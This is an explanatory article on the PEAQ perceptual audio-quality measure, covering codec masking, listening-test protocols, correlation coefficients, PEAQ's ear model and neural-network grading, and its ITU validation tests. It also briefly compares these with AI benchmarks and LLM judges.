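# Do perceptual-quality measures such as PEAQ predict listener scores, and what follows for AI benchmarks?

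## Listening tests, objective measures and benchmarks

Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality (PEAQ) is an algorithm that estimates how people would grade the sound of a compressed recording. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and broadcasting standards, adopted it in 1998 as Recommendation BS.1387. The current edition is ITU's *Method for objective measurements of perceived audio quality* (2023). Engineers use PEAQ when they cannot wait for a listening test, in which people grade processed recordings under a fixed protocol. Its output is a proxy for listeners' opinions, measured in their place because those opinions are slow or expensive to obtain.

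Developers of AI models make the same kind of substitution. Having people grade everything a language model writes takes too long, so developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule for short answers can be a match against an answer key. Longer answers are harder to score because the same content can be worded in many ways, and language models are the best tools for recognising when two wordings mean the same thing. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Common rules for these evaluations are recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting comments on a draft guide in March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

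Audio engineers can compare their automatic scores with about three decades of listening tests, which makes audio a good field for studying when an automatic measure predicts human judgments. The lessons may not transfer from codecs to AI models, because a language model often has no equivalent of the original recording that a codec is meant to reproduce.

### Compression and masking

A compact disc holds 44,100 samples per second for each of two channels, at 16 bits per sample, or about 1.4 million bits per second. A codec is a program that compresses audio and reconstructs it. A lossy codec saves space by reconstructing only an approximation of the original. Kohlrausch (2007) wrote in *The perceptual basis for audio compression* that the best codecs of the time achieved CD quality in the great majority of cases at 92,000 bits per second, roughly a fifteenth of the disc's rate.

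Simply storing each sample with fewer bits does not achieve this, because the coarser rounding adds an error that behaves like noise and grows by 6 decibels (dB) for every bit removed. The decibel is a logarithmic unit, so each step of 10 dB multiplies a ratio of powers by ten. Codecs can use coarse rounding because of masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in frequency and time. HyperPhysics' *Masking* gives the everyday example of running water drowning out a voice from across the room. Kohlrausch writes that a band of noise becomes inaudible once it is about 6 dB weaker than music in the same frequency range. Keeping the noise 10 dB below the music at all times would take only 2 bits per sample.

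The real figures depend on the sounds involved. In *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues give about 6 dB for noise masking a tone or other noise, but close to 30 dB for a pure tone masking noise. Masking also has some effect for 100 to 200 milliseconds after a loud sound stops, but for no more than about 5 milliseconds before it starts.

A typical codec of this family splits a short stretch of the recording into many narrow frequency bands. A model of hearing estimates how much noise the music would mask in each frequency region, and the codec rounds the values in the bands so that the rounding noise stays below that estimate as far as possible. It then packs the rounded values into a stream of bits. Where the music doesn't mask the noise, listeners hear an artefact, an audible fault that compression adds to a recording. Castanets are a well-known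 problem because the codec spreads rounding noise across a window of about 20 milliseconds. Some of that noise falls in the quiet just before the click, too early for the click to mask it.

The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to sound quality because it compares the total power of the music with the total power of the error and ignores where the error falls. *PEAQ* (Thiede, Treurniet and colleagues, 2000), the designers' description of the standard, illustrates this with the "13-dB miracle". At 13 dB, far below the nearly 100 dB of a CD at full volume, the noise carries about a twentieth of the music's power, yet it is almost inaudible if its spectrum follows that of the music. Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the demonstration to JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg, who made musical examples with the same ratio that sound very different depending on where the noise lies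 in frequency and time. Johnston (1988), in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria*, had already built a codec around a masking curve and reported that it sounded better than published codecs at the same bit rate.

### What a listener does

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), known to engineers as BS.1116, sets out the protocol for testing codecs whose faults are hard to hear. The listeners are experts, and on the first morning they spend up to three hours in small groups listening to all the material to learn what the artefacts sound like.

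Then each listener grades alone. Each trial presents three versions of an excerpt, usually 10 to 25 seconds long, labeled A, B and C. A is always the original, or reference. B and C are, in random order, the codec's output and a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference. The listener can switch freely among the three and repeat any passage, and grades both B and C on how far they differ from A. A grade of 5.0 means that the difference is imperceptible, 4.0 perceptible but not annoying, 3.0 slightly annoying, 2.0 annoying and 1.0 very annoying, with decimals allowed in between. Only one of the two versions may receive 5.0, so an unsure listener has to guess. A listener who prefers the altered version to the original must still mark it down, because every difference counts as an impairment.

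The two grades give one number, the subjective difference grade:

SDG = grade of the codec's output − grade of the hidden reference

Suppose B receives 5.0 and C receives 3.8. If C was the codec's output, the SDG is −1.2. If C was the hidden reference, the listener has mistaken the original for the copy and the SDG is +1.2. Ideally, the SDG lies between 0, for no audible difference, and −4. A codec's score for an excerpt is the average SDG over listeners. Guessing produces positive and negative SDGs that cancel out, so the experimenters can test statistically whether each listener's average is below zero and exclude the data of those who fail.

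BS.1116 is poor at separating mediocre codecs, whose faults are obvious. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) prescribes MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") for these codecs. After training, the listener sees a screen with one slider for each version of a ten-second excerpt. The versions are the output of each codec under test, a hidden copy of the original, and two anchors, one with everything above 3.5 kHz filtered out and one with everything above 7 kHz filtered out. A test of eight codecs has eleven sliders, plus a button for the open reference. ITU advises against more than twelve signals in a trial.

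The listener plays the versions in any order, as often as necessary, and rates each with a slider from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. At least one version must receive 100, since the original is hidden among them. According to the ITU, people tend to form a rough impression first, then sort the versions, then settle on grades. Comparing the versions directly makes the protocol sensitive. If two codecs both sound far worse than the original but differ only a little from each other, a listener who heard each only beside the original could easily miss that difference. Experimenters exclude anyone who grades the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%.

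The mean opinion score (MOS) is a simpler quantity, the average of listeners' votes, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Votes of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 give a MOS of 4.0. ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) allows tests in which listeners grade single recordings without hearing an original for reference. The source of a published MOS matters because a model's estimate and the listener score it estimates can both be called MOS. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* sets out separate terms for values from listeners, objective models and network-planning models.

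Listening tests under the BS.1116 rules take so much work that people look for a substitute. In a modest test of six codecs, ITU's suggestion of about one and a half excerpts per codec gives nine excerpts, so each listener faces 54 trials. A session should hold no more than 10 to 15 trials and last no more than 20 to 30 minutes, followed by a rest at least as long. With about two hours of grading, an hour and a half of rest and three hours of training, the test takes each listener a working day. Twenty listeners are often enough under tight control, but nearly faultless codecs call for more because more people will fail the screening. Beforehand, skilled listeners must search for excerpts that put each codec under stress, because easy material shows no differences. Tests over loudspeakers also need a room that meets limits on size, echo and background noise. If an engineer later changes a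 codec, the new version has no grades until it is tested too.

### Measures with and without a reference

An objective measure is an algorithm that estimates perceived audio quality without listeners. PEAQ is a full-reference measure, so it compares the codec's output with the original. It takes both signals, aligned in time, models how the ear would process each, and converts the differences into an objective difference grade (ODG), its prediction of the SDG. A no-reference measure uses only the output.

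Thiede and colleagues explain why they needed the original recording. People know roughly what a piano sounds like, so they can tell that a clipped recording of one is bad without hearing the source. Computer programs of the time had little such knowledge, so the original stood in for it. This is only a partial solution, because if the original is noisy and processing makes it more pleasant, a listener may rate the result higher than a strict comparison would. A program cannot easily predict this without knowing what ideal sound the listener has in mind. A no-reference measure needs a standard for good sound that comes entirely from other sources, typically recordings that people have already graded. AI evaluation has the same division, since an answer key serves as a reference, while an LLM judge that grades an essay on its merits usually works without one.

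ITU notes that either kind of measure can be checked only by comparing it with listening tests, which are themselves imperfect estimates of perception. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation.

### Three correlation coefficients

Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means perfect agreement of the kind in question, 0 means none, and −1 means that one set of scores falls as the other rises. The three in common use can disagree badly over the same data. Here are invented scores for five codecs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

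| Codec | Listeners' score | Measure's score | Rank by listeners | Rank by measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 78 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 78 | 84 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 26 | 26 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's coefficient, r, shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Write each score as its distance from the average of its column, which is 70 in both cases. The listeners' distances are 14, 12, 10, 8 and −44, and the measure's are 8, 10, 12, 14 and −44. Multiply the two distances for each codec and add up the products:

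112 + 120 + 120 + 112 + 1,936 = 2,400

The correlation r is the sum of the products, 2,400, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Each column's squares add up to 2,440, so r = 2,400 / 2,440 = 0.98. This correlation is high, but codec E alone contributes 1,936 of the 2,400.

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a codec's two ranks and n is the number of codecs. The differences here are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

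Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five codecs make ten pairs. The measure puts the four pairs that include E in the same order as listeners do, and the six pairs among A, B, C and D in the opposite order, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

So the same measure scores 0.98, 0 or −0.2, depending on the coefficient. Without codec E, all three coefficients are −1. The measure could be used to catch a broken codec, but someone using it to choose among the four good ones would pick D, which listeners liked least of the four.

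None of the coefficients measures how large the errors are. If the measure had scored every codec 20 points lower, all three values would be unchanged. The ITU therefore also counts outliers, which are predictions that miss the listeners' grade by more than a set tolerance, and warns that there can be an unacceptable number of them even when the correlation is fairly high.

Agreement also depends on what each row of the table represents. Here each row is a codec, with scores averaged over many excerpts, so the agreement is at system level. A researcher can instead give each recording its own row and compute agreement at item level. Item-level agreement is often lower, because averaging over excerpts cancels some of the random error in both columns. A measure that ranks codecs well on average may still be unreliable for any one recording.

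## How PEAQ computes its grade

PEAQ computes the ODG in three stages. First, an ear model estimates how strongly the original and the codec's output would each excite every region of the inner ear from moment to moment. PEAQ then computes a few features, called model output variables (MOVs), that describe how the two estimates differ. Finally, a small neural network combines the MOVs into the grade. The ITU specifies two versions. The Basic version is fast enough for real-time monitoring, while the Advanced version needs about four times as much computation and is designed for the highest possible accuracy.

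PEAQ might compare a clarinet phrase with a coded copy of it. Both files must have 48,000 samples per second and line up to within 24 samples, or half a millisecond. PEAQ does not align them, so the user must do that first. The user must also state the playback level, because masking depends on it. If the level is unknown, the ITU recommends assuming that a full-scale tone reaches 92 dB.

### From waveform to excitation pattern

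The Basic version cuts both recordings into frames of 2,048 samples, each about 43 milliseconds long. Each frame overlaps the one before it by half, so a new frame starts every 21 milliseconds. A window function fades each frame in and out, and a Fourier transform converts it into 1,024 spectral lines, 23.4 Hz apart. PEAQ processes the left and right channels separately.

The outer and middle ear pass some frequencies better than others. PEAQ imitates this by changing the level of each spectral line by W decibels, where f is the frequency in kilohertz:

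W = −2.184 f^(−0.8) + 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) − 0.001 f^3.6

The first term weakens low frequencies, by about 14 dB at 100 Hz. The middle term boosts the region around 3.3 kHz, where hearing is very sensitive, and the last term weakens the highest frequencies.

Next, PEAQ groups the lines into bands that match the ear's frequency scale. Each frequency makes the basilar membrane in the inner ear vibrate most strongly at a particular place. Equal distances along the membrane correspond roughly to equal steps on the Bark scale, which PEAQ approximates as z = 7 arsinh(f / 650), with f in hertz. The Basic version uses 109 bands between 80 Hz and 18 kHz, nearly all a quarter of a Bark wide. The lowest band is 23 Hz wide and the highest more than 600 Hz. PEAQ adds up the energy in each band and adds a small constant for the ear's internal noise, which comes from blood flow and spontaneous nerve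 activity.

A pure tone also excites the membrane on either side of its own place. PEAQ therefore spreads each band's energy to its neighbours. Towards lower frequencies the energy always falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher frequencies it falls by

24 + 230/f − 0.2 L dB per Bark,

where f is the band's frequency in hertz and L its level in decibels. For a 1 kHz tone at 60 dB the slope is 24 + 0.2 − 12 = 12.2 dB per Bark. At 80 dB it is only 8.2, so a loud note hides more of what lies above it than a soft one does. Where the spread energies of several bands overlap, PEAQ raises each to the power 0.4, adds them, and raises the sum to the power 2.5. Before a final normalisation, two equal contributions come out 7.5 dB stronger than one, where plain addition would give 3 dB.

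Lastly, PEAQ smears the energies over time, because masking continues after a sound stops. Increases in energy take effect immediately, but decreases are gradual, with a time constant of 30 milliseconds at 100 Hz and about 8 milliseconds at high frequencies. The result is the excitation pattern, which has one energy value for each band and frame.

The Fourier-based ear model's 43-millisecond frames are too coarse for some artefacts and for the brief masking before a loud sound, which the model leaves out. The Advanced version adds a second ear model, a bank of 40 filter pairs with centre frequencies from 50 Hz to 18 kHz. The lowest filter responds over 30 milliseconds and the highest over about one, so the model, like human hearing, resolves time more finely at high frequencies. The filters' output goes through weighting and spreading steps similar to those in the Fourier model. The second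 model also includes masking before a loud sound, and it produces an excitation pattern every 4 milliseconds. The Advanced version still runs the Fourier model, with 55 wider bands, because two of its MOVs depend on it.

### Setting aside changes in level and tone colour

If the codec made the clarinet slightly quieter or duller, a direct comparison of the patterns would show a large difference that listeners might barely mind. Thiede and colleagues write that people generally find such linear distortions less objectionable than added noise. PEAQ therefore adapts the two patterns to each other before it measures noise loudness.

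It begins with the overall level. Let P be the excitation in each band, smoothed over time, and let the sums run over all bands:

LevCorr = (Σ √(P_test × P_ref) / Σ P_test)²

If the codec halves the energy everywhere, LevCorr is 2, and PEAQ divides the original's pattern by 2. If LevCorr is below 1, PEAQ instead multiplies the test signal's pattern by LevCorr. It always scales down the stronger signal, because amplifying the weaker one could make inaudible components audible.

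PEAQ then applies a similar step to each band. It calculates how much of the original's recent rise and fall reappears in the output. If the top bands of the coded clarinet follow the original at half its energy, PEAQ halves the original's energy in those bands too. The designers assume that noise added by the codec does not rise and fall with the original, so this step should leave the noise in place. Properly separating added noise from changes in level would take a full model of how listeners recognise sounds, which the designers did not have.

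The Advanced version separately measures the linear distortion that adaptation removes. Its MOV for this, AvgLinDist, is the loudness of the difference between the original's pattern before and after adaptation. The Basic version uses a cruder measure, the highest frequency at which each recording still has energy clearly above its noise floor.

### Noise-to-mask ratio

PEAQ compares the recordings in two main ways. It can compute an error and check it against a masking threshold, or it can compare the two excitation patterns directly. According to Thiede and colleagues, researchers can verify a threshold directly in masking experiments, while excitation patterns are closer to the physiology and a better starting point for complex effects.

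The noise-to-mask ratio uses a threshold. PEAQ subtracts the weighted magnitude spectrum of one recording from that of the other and groups the squared differences into bands. Because it subtracts magnitudes and not waveforms, small delays and phase shifts do little harm. The threshold, or mask, lies 3 dB below the original's excitation up to about 2 kHz, and the gap widens to almost 7 dB in the highest band. For one frame with Z bands,

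NMR = 10 log₁₀ [(1/Z) Σ (error energy / mask energy)]

Here is an invented frame with three bands instead of 109:

| Band centre | Original's excitation | Gap | Mask | Error | Error relative to mask | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 503 Hz | 70 dB | 3 dB | 67 dB | 57 dB | −10 dB | 0.10 |
| 1,493 Hz | 60 dB | 3 dB | 57 dB | 60 dB | +3 dB | 2.00 |
| 6,497 Hz | 45 dB | 5 dB | 40 dB | 20 dB | −20 dB | 0.01 |

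The ratios add up to 2.11 and average 0.70, so the NMR of the frame is 10 log₁₀ 0.70 = −1.5 dB. The error in the middle band is 3 dB above the mask, even though a negative NMR suggests that the noise is inaudible. The Basic version has a separate MOV for such cases, RelDistFrames. It is the share of frames in which the error exceeds the mask by 1.5 dB or more in at least one band, as it does here.

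The versions also average the NMR differently over time. Suppose the next frame is much worse, with an average energy ratio of 100, or +20 dB. The Basic version averages the ratios and then converts to decibels, which gives 17 dB. The Advanced version averages the decibel values, which gives 9 dB. A short burst of noise therefore affects the Basic version's figure much more.

Unlike a strict loudness calculation, which returns zero for every inaudible error, the NMR shows how far an inaudible error is below the masking threshold. An error with an NMR of −15 dB is further below it than one with an NMR of −2 dB.

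### Loudness of added and missing sound

Partial noise loudness estimates how loud the distortion sounds while the music partly masks it. In each band, PEAQ computes

NL = (T/s_test)^0.23 × [(1 + max(s_test E_test − s_ref E_ref, 0) / (T + β s_ref E_ref))^0.23 − 1]

E is the adapted excitation, T is the ear's internal noise, and s is a factor that grows as the signal fluctuates more. β = exp(−α (E_test − E_ref) / E_ref) controls how much masking the original provides, where α is 1.5 in the Basic version and 2.5 in the Advanced version.

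With T and both s factors set to 1 and α set to 1.5, suppose the codec adds 100 units of energy to near silence, raising the excitation from 1 to 101. NL is then 101^0.23 − 1 = 1.89. If the codec adds the same 100 units to a note with an excitation of 1,000, β is 0.86 and NL is only 0.026, so the note reduces the loudness of the same noise about seventyfold. The designers chose the formula to agree with an established loudness model when there is no masker, and to behave like a ratio of noise to masker near the threshold of hearing.

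The formula returns nothing when the output has lost energy, because the difference inside it cannot fall below zero. The Advanced version therefore runs the calculation a second time with the original and the output swapped, using slightly different constants. This gives the loudness of the missing components. After averaging over time, it combines the two:

RmsNoiseLoudAsym = RmsNoiseLoud + 0.5 × RmsMissingComponents

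A codec that adds sound with a loudness of 0.6 and removes nothing gets 0.6, while one that removes sound of the same loudness and adds nothing gets 0.3. Removed sound counts half as much because of how people organise what they hear. When part of a clarinet note disappears, the rest still sounds like one clarinet. When an unrelated component appears, listeners may hear a second sound next to the clarinet, which is more annoying than its loudness alone would suggest. Thiede and colleagues call the rule a simplification. Predicting how annoying a particular new component is would require a model of how listeners group sounds into objects.

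### Modulation and harmonic structure

Noise can also make a steady note sound rough by disturbing its envelope, the slow rise and fall of its strength. To measure this, PEAQ raises the excitation in each band to the power 0.3, which approximates loudness. It then divides the average speed at which this value changes by a term that grows with its average size. The result is the band's modulation, Mod, and the modulation difference is

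ModDiff = w × |Mod_test − Mod_ref| / (offset + Mod_ref)

PEAQ averages this difference over the bands and multiplies by 100. The Basic version has three MOVs of this kind. In one of them, AvgModDiff2, the offset is 0.01, and the weight w is 1 for modulation that the codec adds but 0.1 for modulation it removes. If the modulation in a band rises from 1 to 3, the difference is 2/1.01 = 1.98. If it falls from 3 to 1, the difference is 0.1 × 2/3.01 = 0.07. So although the Basic version lacks the rule about missing components, it too penalises additions more than losses.

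The error harmonic structure (EHS) is meant for instruments such as the clarinet or the harpsichord, whose spectra have regularly spaced peaks separated by deep valleys. Noise is more likely to stay audible in the valleys, so the audible error can have the same regular spacing and sound like a tone, which makes it easier to notice. PEAQ takes the difference between the logarithms of the reference and test signals' spectra and correlates it with copies of itself shifted by 1 to 256 spectral lines, or up to 6 kHz. If the error has peaks every 1,000 Hz, the correlation rises each time the shift reaches a multiple of 1,000 Hz. A second Fourier transform turns this repetition into a single peak. The EHS is the height of that peak, averaged over frames and multiplied by 1,000.

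The remaining two MOVs of the Basic version concern detection. MFPD estimates the probability that a listener would notice any difference at the worst moment of the recording, and ADB estimates the size of the distortion in frames where a listener would more likely than not notice a difference.

### Averaging over time

A clip of 10 to 20 seconds contains hundreds of frames, and PEAQ must reduce each MOV to one number per recording. For noise loudness it uses the root mean square, which gives bad frames more weight than a plain average does. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, the plain average is 2 and the root mean square is about 2.6. For MFPD, PEAQ takes a maximum instead, on the assumption that the worst distortion dominates a listener's opinion. For the loudness and modulation MOVs, PEAQ ignores the first half second.

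Some of PEAQ's design choices depend on the listening test it is supposed to predict. For example, MFPD has an optional forgetting factor, which reduces the effect of distortions early in a clip. The ITU turns it off because listeners in a BS.1116 test can replay any passage as often as they like. A prediction for people who hear a clip only once might need a different setting.

### From the MOVs to a grade

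The network first rescales each MOV so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each hidden unit then computes a weighted sum of the rescaled MOVs, adds a constant, and passes the result through the S-shaped function sig(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, plus another constant, is the distortion index (DI). Despite its name, a higher distortion index means better predicted quality. The last step converts it into a grade:

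ODG = −3.98 + 4.20 × sig(DI)

A DI of 0 gives an ODG of −3.98 + 2.10 = −1.88. The ODG always lies between −3.98 and 0.22, so PEAQ can return a slightly positive grade for an excellent copy. The S-shaped mapping from DI to ODG compresses both ends of the scale. Raising the DI from 0 to 1 improves the grade by 0.97, but raising it from 3 to 4 improves it by only 0.12. The DI can therefore distinguish between very good codecs, or between very bad ones, whose ODGs are nearly the same.

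| | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Ear model | Fourier transform | Fourier transform and filter bank |
| Loudness of the distortion | RmsNoiseLoud | RmsNoiseLoudAsym |
| Changes in modulation | WinModDiff1, AvgModDiff1, AvgModDiff2 | RmsModDiff |
| Linear distortion | BandwidthRef, BandwidthTest | AvgLinDist |
| Noise against mask | Total NMR, RelDistFrames | Segmental NMR |
| Detection | MFPD, ADB | none |
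| Harmonic structure of the error | EHS | EHS |
| MOVs | 11 | 5 |
| Hidden units | 3 | 5 |
| Weights and constants in the network | 40 | 36 |

The Basic version has more MOVs than the Advanced version, partly to make up for its poor time resolution. Thiede and colleagues tried adding the detection probability and the share of disturbed frames to the Advanced version, but found no significant improvement.

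ITU publishes the correct distortion index of both versions for 16 pairs of recordings. The two versions' ODGs differ by less than 0.2 for ten pairs, but for one coded clarinet recording the Basic version gives −2.33 and the Advanced version −1.44. On the listeners' scale, −2.33 is a little worse than "slightly annoying", and −1.44 is about halfway between that and "perceptible but not annoying". A published PEAQ score is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is known.

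The grade also depends on which program computes it. An implementation conforms to the standard if it reproduces all 16 distortion indices to within 0.02. Kabal (2003), in *An Examination and Interpretation of ITU-R BS.1387*, concluded that nobody could achieve this from the published text alone. Graduate students at McGill University had written two independent versions, and these did not always give reasonable results. Kabal found the description of EHS ambiguous, and noted that the standard lists no MOV values for the test recordings, so a programmer with a wrong answer cannot tell which feature caused it. Kabal also found that the text and sample code for the filter bank contradict each other. The text specifies smoothing over 100 milliseconds, but the code hardly smooths at all, because it gives more than 99% of the weight to the newest value. The 2023 edition still contains the same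 code. *GstPEAQ* (Holters and Zölzer, 2015) reports that only one existing implementation met the conformance requirements 17 years after the standard appeared. The open-source program it presents came closer than two earlier ones but did not conform either.

### Features from hearing research and a fitted mapping

PEAQ's ear model and MOVs come largely from hearing research. The developers adjusted the network's weights until the ODG matched average SDGs as closely as possible for recordings from listening tests held between 1990 and 1997. To avoid overfitting the Basic network to its 610 training recordings, they repeatedly held back a fifth of them and noted when further training began to worsen predictions for that fifth.

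The separation is imperfect because the developers also used listening-test results to choose features. They chose the Advanced version's five MOVs by testing how well different combinations predicted grades for recordings held back from training. They also preferred their approximation of the Bark scale to more precise ones because it predicted quality better. Still, either part can fail without the other, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

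The MOVs fail when they miss something that listeners respond to. If two coded clarinets produce the same MOVs but listeners grade them differently, no set of weights can give them different grades. No MOV represents familiarity, for example, although people find a small distortion much harder to hear if they have not learned what it sounds like. A measure of the music's complexity, intended to capture this effect, improved agreement with some listening tests and worsened it with others. Thiede and colleagues suspect that training listeners before some of those tests had already reduced the effect.

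The mapping fails when the MOVs register a difference correctly but the weights turn it into the wrong grade. This can easily happen with a new type of codec, whose artefacts may produce combinations of MOVs that were rare or absent in the 1990s data. The weights offer little protection against this, because training only required the total to come out right for recordings like those in the tests, and each weight did not have to make sense by itself. In the Basic version, the share of disturbed frames enters the three hidden units with weights of −1.80, −0.50 and −0.62, and these units enter the distortion index with weights of −3.82, 4.11 and 4.63. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 6.89 − 2.07 − 2.87 = 1.95. When the three units respond equally steeply, more frames with audible noise raise the predicted grade if the other ten MOVs stay the same. Those MOVs rarely stay the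 same, since added noise usually also raises the noise-to-mask ratio and the noise loudness.

MOV values outside the range of the training data carry a similar risk. Kabal quotes two other implementers, Baumgarte and Lerch, who warn that unless the program limits each MOV to that range, the ODG can rise substantially while the real quality falls. The standard's formula has no such limit, and Kabal was unsure whether adding one would be right.

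An engineer who finds that PEAQ disagrees with listeners therefore needs to know whether the weights or the features are at fault. New weights are easy to fit if recent listening tests are available, whereas a missing feature calls for new research on hearing. *Can we still use PEAQ?* (2022) found evidence of both problems. It reports that a mapping fitted to newer data can greatly improve the predictions, and that the loudness feature, though still competitive with newer measures, works better for some kinds of signal than for others.

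## The validation tests behind the standard

PEAQ's developers fitted its network to listening tests, so agreement with those same tests is weak evidence that PEAQ can predict the results of new ones. The ITU therefore withheld some recordings from the developers for a final check. It had first compared several rival measures, and the developers created PEAQ because none of those measures satisfied the ITU's committee.

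### The contest between existing measures

In 1994 the ITU set up a task group and invited proposals. The ITU lists six: DIX, NMR, PAQM, PERCEVAL, POM and the Toolbox Approach. Thiede and colleagues add a seventh, OASE. All of them used a model of hearing to compare the processed recording with the original, but they derived different features from the comparison. For tuning, the task group gave every team a first database, DB1, which contained recordings and grades from listening tests held between 1990 and 1995.

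In 1996, committee members who had no model in the contest created DB2 so that the models could be tested fairly on material no team had seen. Swedish Radio and the BBC chose the material, and broadcasters in Norway, Denmark and Japan ran the listening tests. DB2 has 91 recordings made from 18 excerpts. Some recordings had passed through one codec up to nine times in a row, and others had ordinary faults such as clipping or digital errors. Swisscom, the Swiss telecommunications company, computed every model's grades as a neutral site. The teams then received half of DB2 to adjust their models, and Swisscom computed the grades again.

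Beerends (1997), one of PAQM's developers, reported in a mailing-list message, *Psycho-acoustic models*, that PAQM had scored highest in the music contest, with a correlation of about 0.85. A related measure from the same laboratory had reached about 0.97 for telephone speech in a separate ITU contest, so music seems to have been the harder problem. A further study found that no model in the music contest was significantly better than the others, and the committee agreed that none met users' requirements. The teams then decided to build a joint model from the best parts of their proposals. The committee kept one of the 1996 models, B3, as a baseline that the joint model should beat.

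### The hidden recordings

The joint model needed new test material, so the committee had a third database, DB3, made in 1997. It has 84 recordings from 27 excerpts, mostly with artefacts from old and new codecs. Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and Swedish Radio ran the tests under the BS.1116 rules, and 75 qualified listeners graded the recordings. That autumn the committee gave the developers 52 of the recordings with their grades and withheld the other 32.

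A second hidden set, CRC97, came from the Communications Research Centre in Ottawa. Soulodre, Grusec and colleagues (1998) describe it in *Subjective Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Two-Channel Audio Codecs* as the first single test to compare MPEG Layer II, Layer III (MP3), AAC, Dolby AC-3 and Lucent's PAC. It had 136 recordings, made by coding each of eight excerpts with 17 combinations of codec and bit rate. In total, the developers had 610 recordings for fitting, including the 52 from DB3, and 168 for the final test.

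The hidden recordings were new to the developers but resembled the training data. Those from DB3 came from the same listening test as the 52 released ones, and many used the same excerpts. CRC97 includes a harpsichord, a bass clarinet, a Dire Straits track and a Suzanne Vega song that also appear in the training databases. Its Layer II and Layer III codecs appear there too. The results therefore show how well PEAQ predicts grades for new combinations of familiar music and mostly familiar codecs, which is easier than predicting grades for a new kind of codec.

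PEAQ's development and testing were also not fully separate. Deutsche Telekom and the Communications Research Centre both ran listening tests, and each employed one of PEAQ's eleven authors. This probably had little effect on the grades, since the listeners did not know which version was the original.

### Four criteria

The committee used four main criteria. The most obvious was the correlation between predicted grades (ODG) and listeners' grades (SDG) across individual recordings. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in listeners' grades that the predictions account for. Thiede and colleagues warn that a few extreme errors can change the correlation drastically.

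The absolute error score (AES) compares PEAQ's errors with the uncertainty of the listening test. For N recordings,

AES = 2 × √[(1/N) Σ ((ODG − SDG) / CI)²]

CI is the 95% confidence margin on either side of the listeners' average, with a minimum of 0.25 grades. Suppose PEAQ misses one recording by 0.5 grades where CI is 0.25, and another by 0.2 where CI is 0.4. The ratios of error to CI are 2 and 0.5, and their squares average 2.125. The AES is twice the square root of that average, or 2.9. A model whose errors are typically no larger than CI scores 2 or less.

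The AES unexpectedly gave too much weight to very good and very bad recordings, because listeners agreed most closely at both ends of the scale. Its designers wanted errors on bad recordings to count for less, but that would have required CI to grow as quality fell. On DB3, one recording strongly influenced the whole result.

The tolerance scheme allowed a band of error around each listener grade, narrow for good recordings and wider for bad ones. The committee measured how far predictions fell outside the band on average. Finally, it measured how often a model failed by counting outliers under several limits. Under one of them, an outlier was a prediction that missed the listeners' average by more than twice the CI.

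### The results

The developers submitted 18 versions of the joint model. The figures for the two that became the standard, and for the older model B3, are:

| | Basic version | Advanced version | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 32 hidden DB3 recordings | 0.671 | 0.828 | 0.710 |
| Correlation, 136 CRC97 recordings | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.656 |
| AES, hidden DB3 recordings (lower is better) | 2.96 | 2.91 | 2.39 |
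| AES, CRC97 (lower is better) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 2.78 |
| Errors above 1.0 grade, all 84 DB3 recordings | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Errors above 1.5 grades, all 84 DB3 recordings | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The Advanced version correlated well with listeners' grades on both hidden sets, accounting for 69% of the variation on DB3 and 72% on CRC97. The Basic version's results were mixed. On DB3 it accounted for only 45%, and the older model, B3, beat it on both correlation and AES. Thiede and colleagues still judge both versions superior to B3, though they call the Basic version's advantage on DB3 less obvious. The counts of large errors support their judgment, but those counts include the 52 recordings used for fitting. Treurniet (2005), another of PEAQ's developers, wrote to a mailing list that tests on new data had given correlations "well over .8". That was true of CRC97 but not of the Basic version on DB3.

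Thirty-two recordings are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.67 from B3's 0.71, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.83. CRC97 is larger, and its grades are spread evenly over most of the scale, whereas at least 80% of DB3's are above −2. A wider spread of quality tends to raise a correlation, which may explain part of the Basic version's better result on CRC97.

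The committee also used the hidden sets to choose among the 18 versions, so the winners' figures are somewhat inflated. Of the last two candidates for the Basic version, one had correlations of 0.671 on DB3 and 0.837 on CRC97, and the other had 0.728 and 0.779. The committee preferred the first, partly because CRC97 was completely unknown to the developers. After that choice, CRC97 was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen version.

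On DB3, the Advanced version of PEAQ had 15 outliers by the twice-CI rule, and it overestimated listeners' quality ratings in 12 of them. The Basic version had 23 outliers and overestimated the ratings in 13. An engineer who relies on PEAQ to catch bad audio would prefer errors that underestimate quality.

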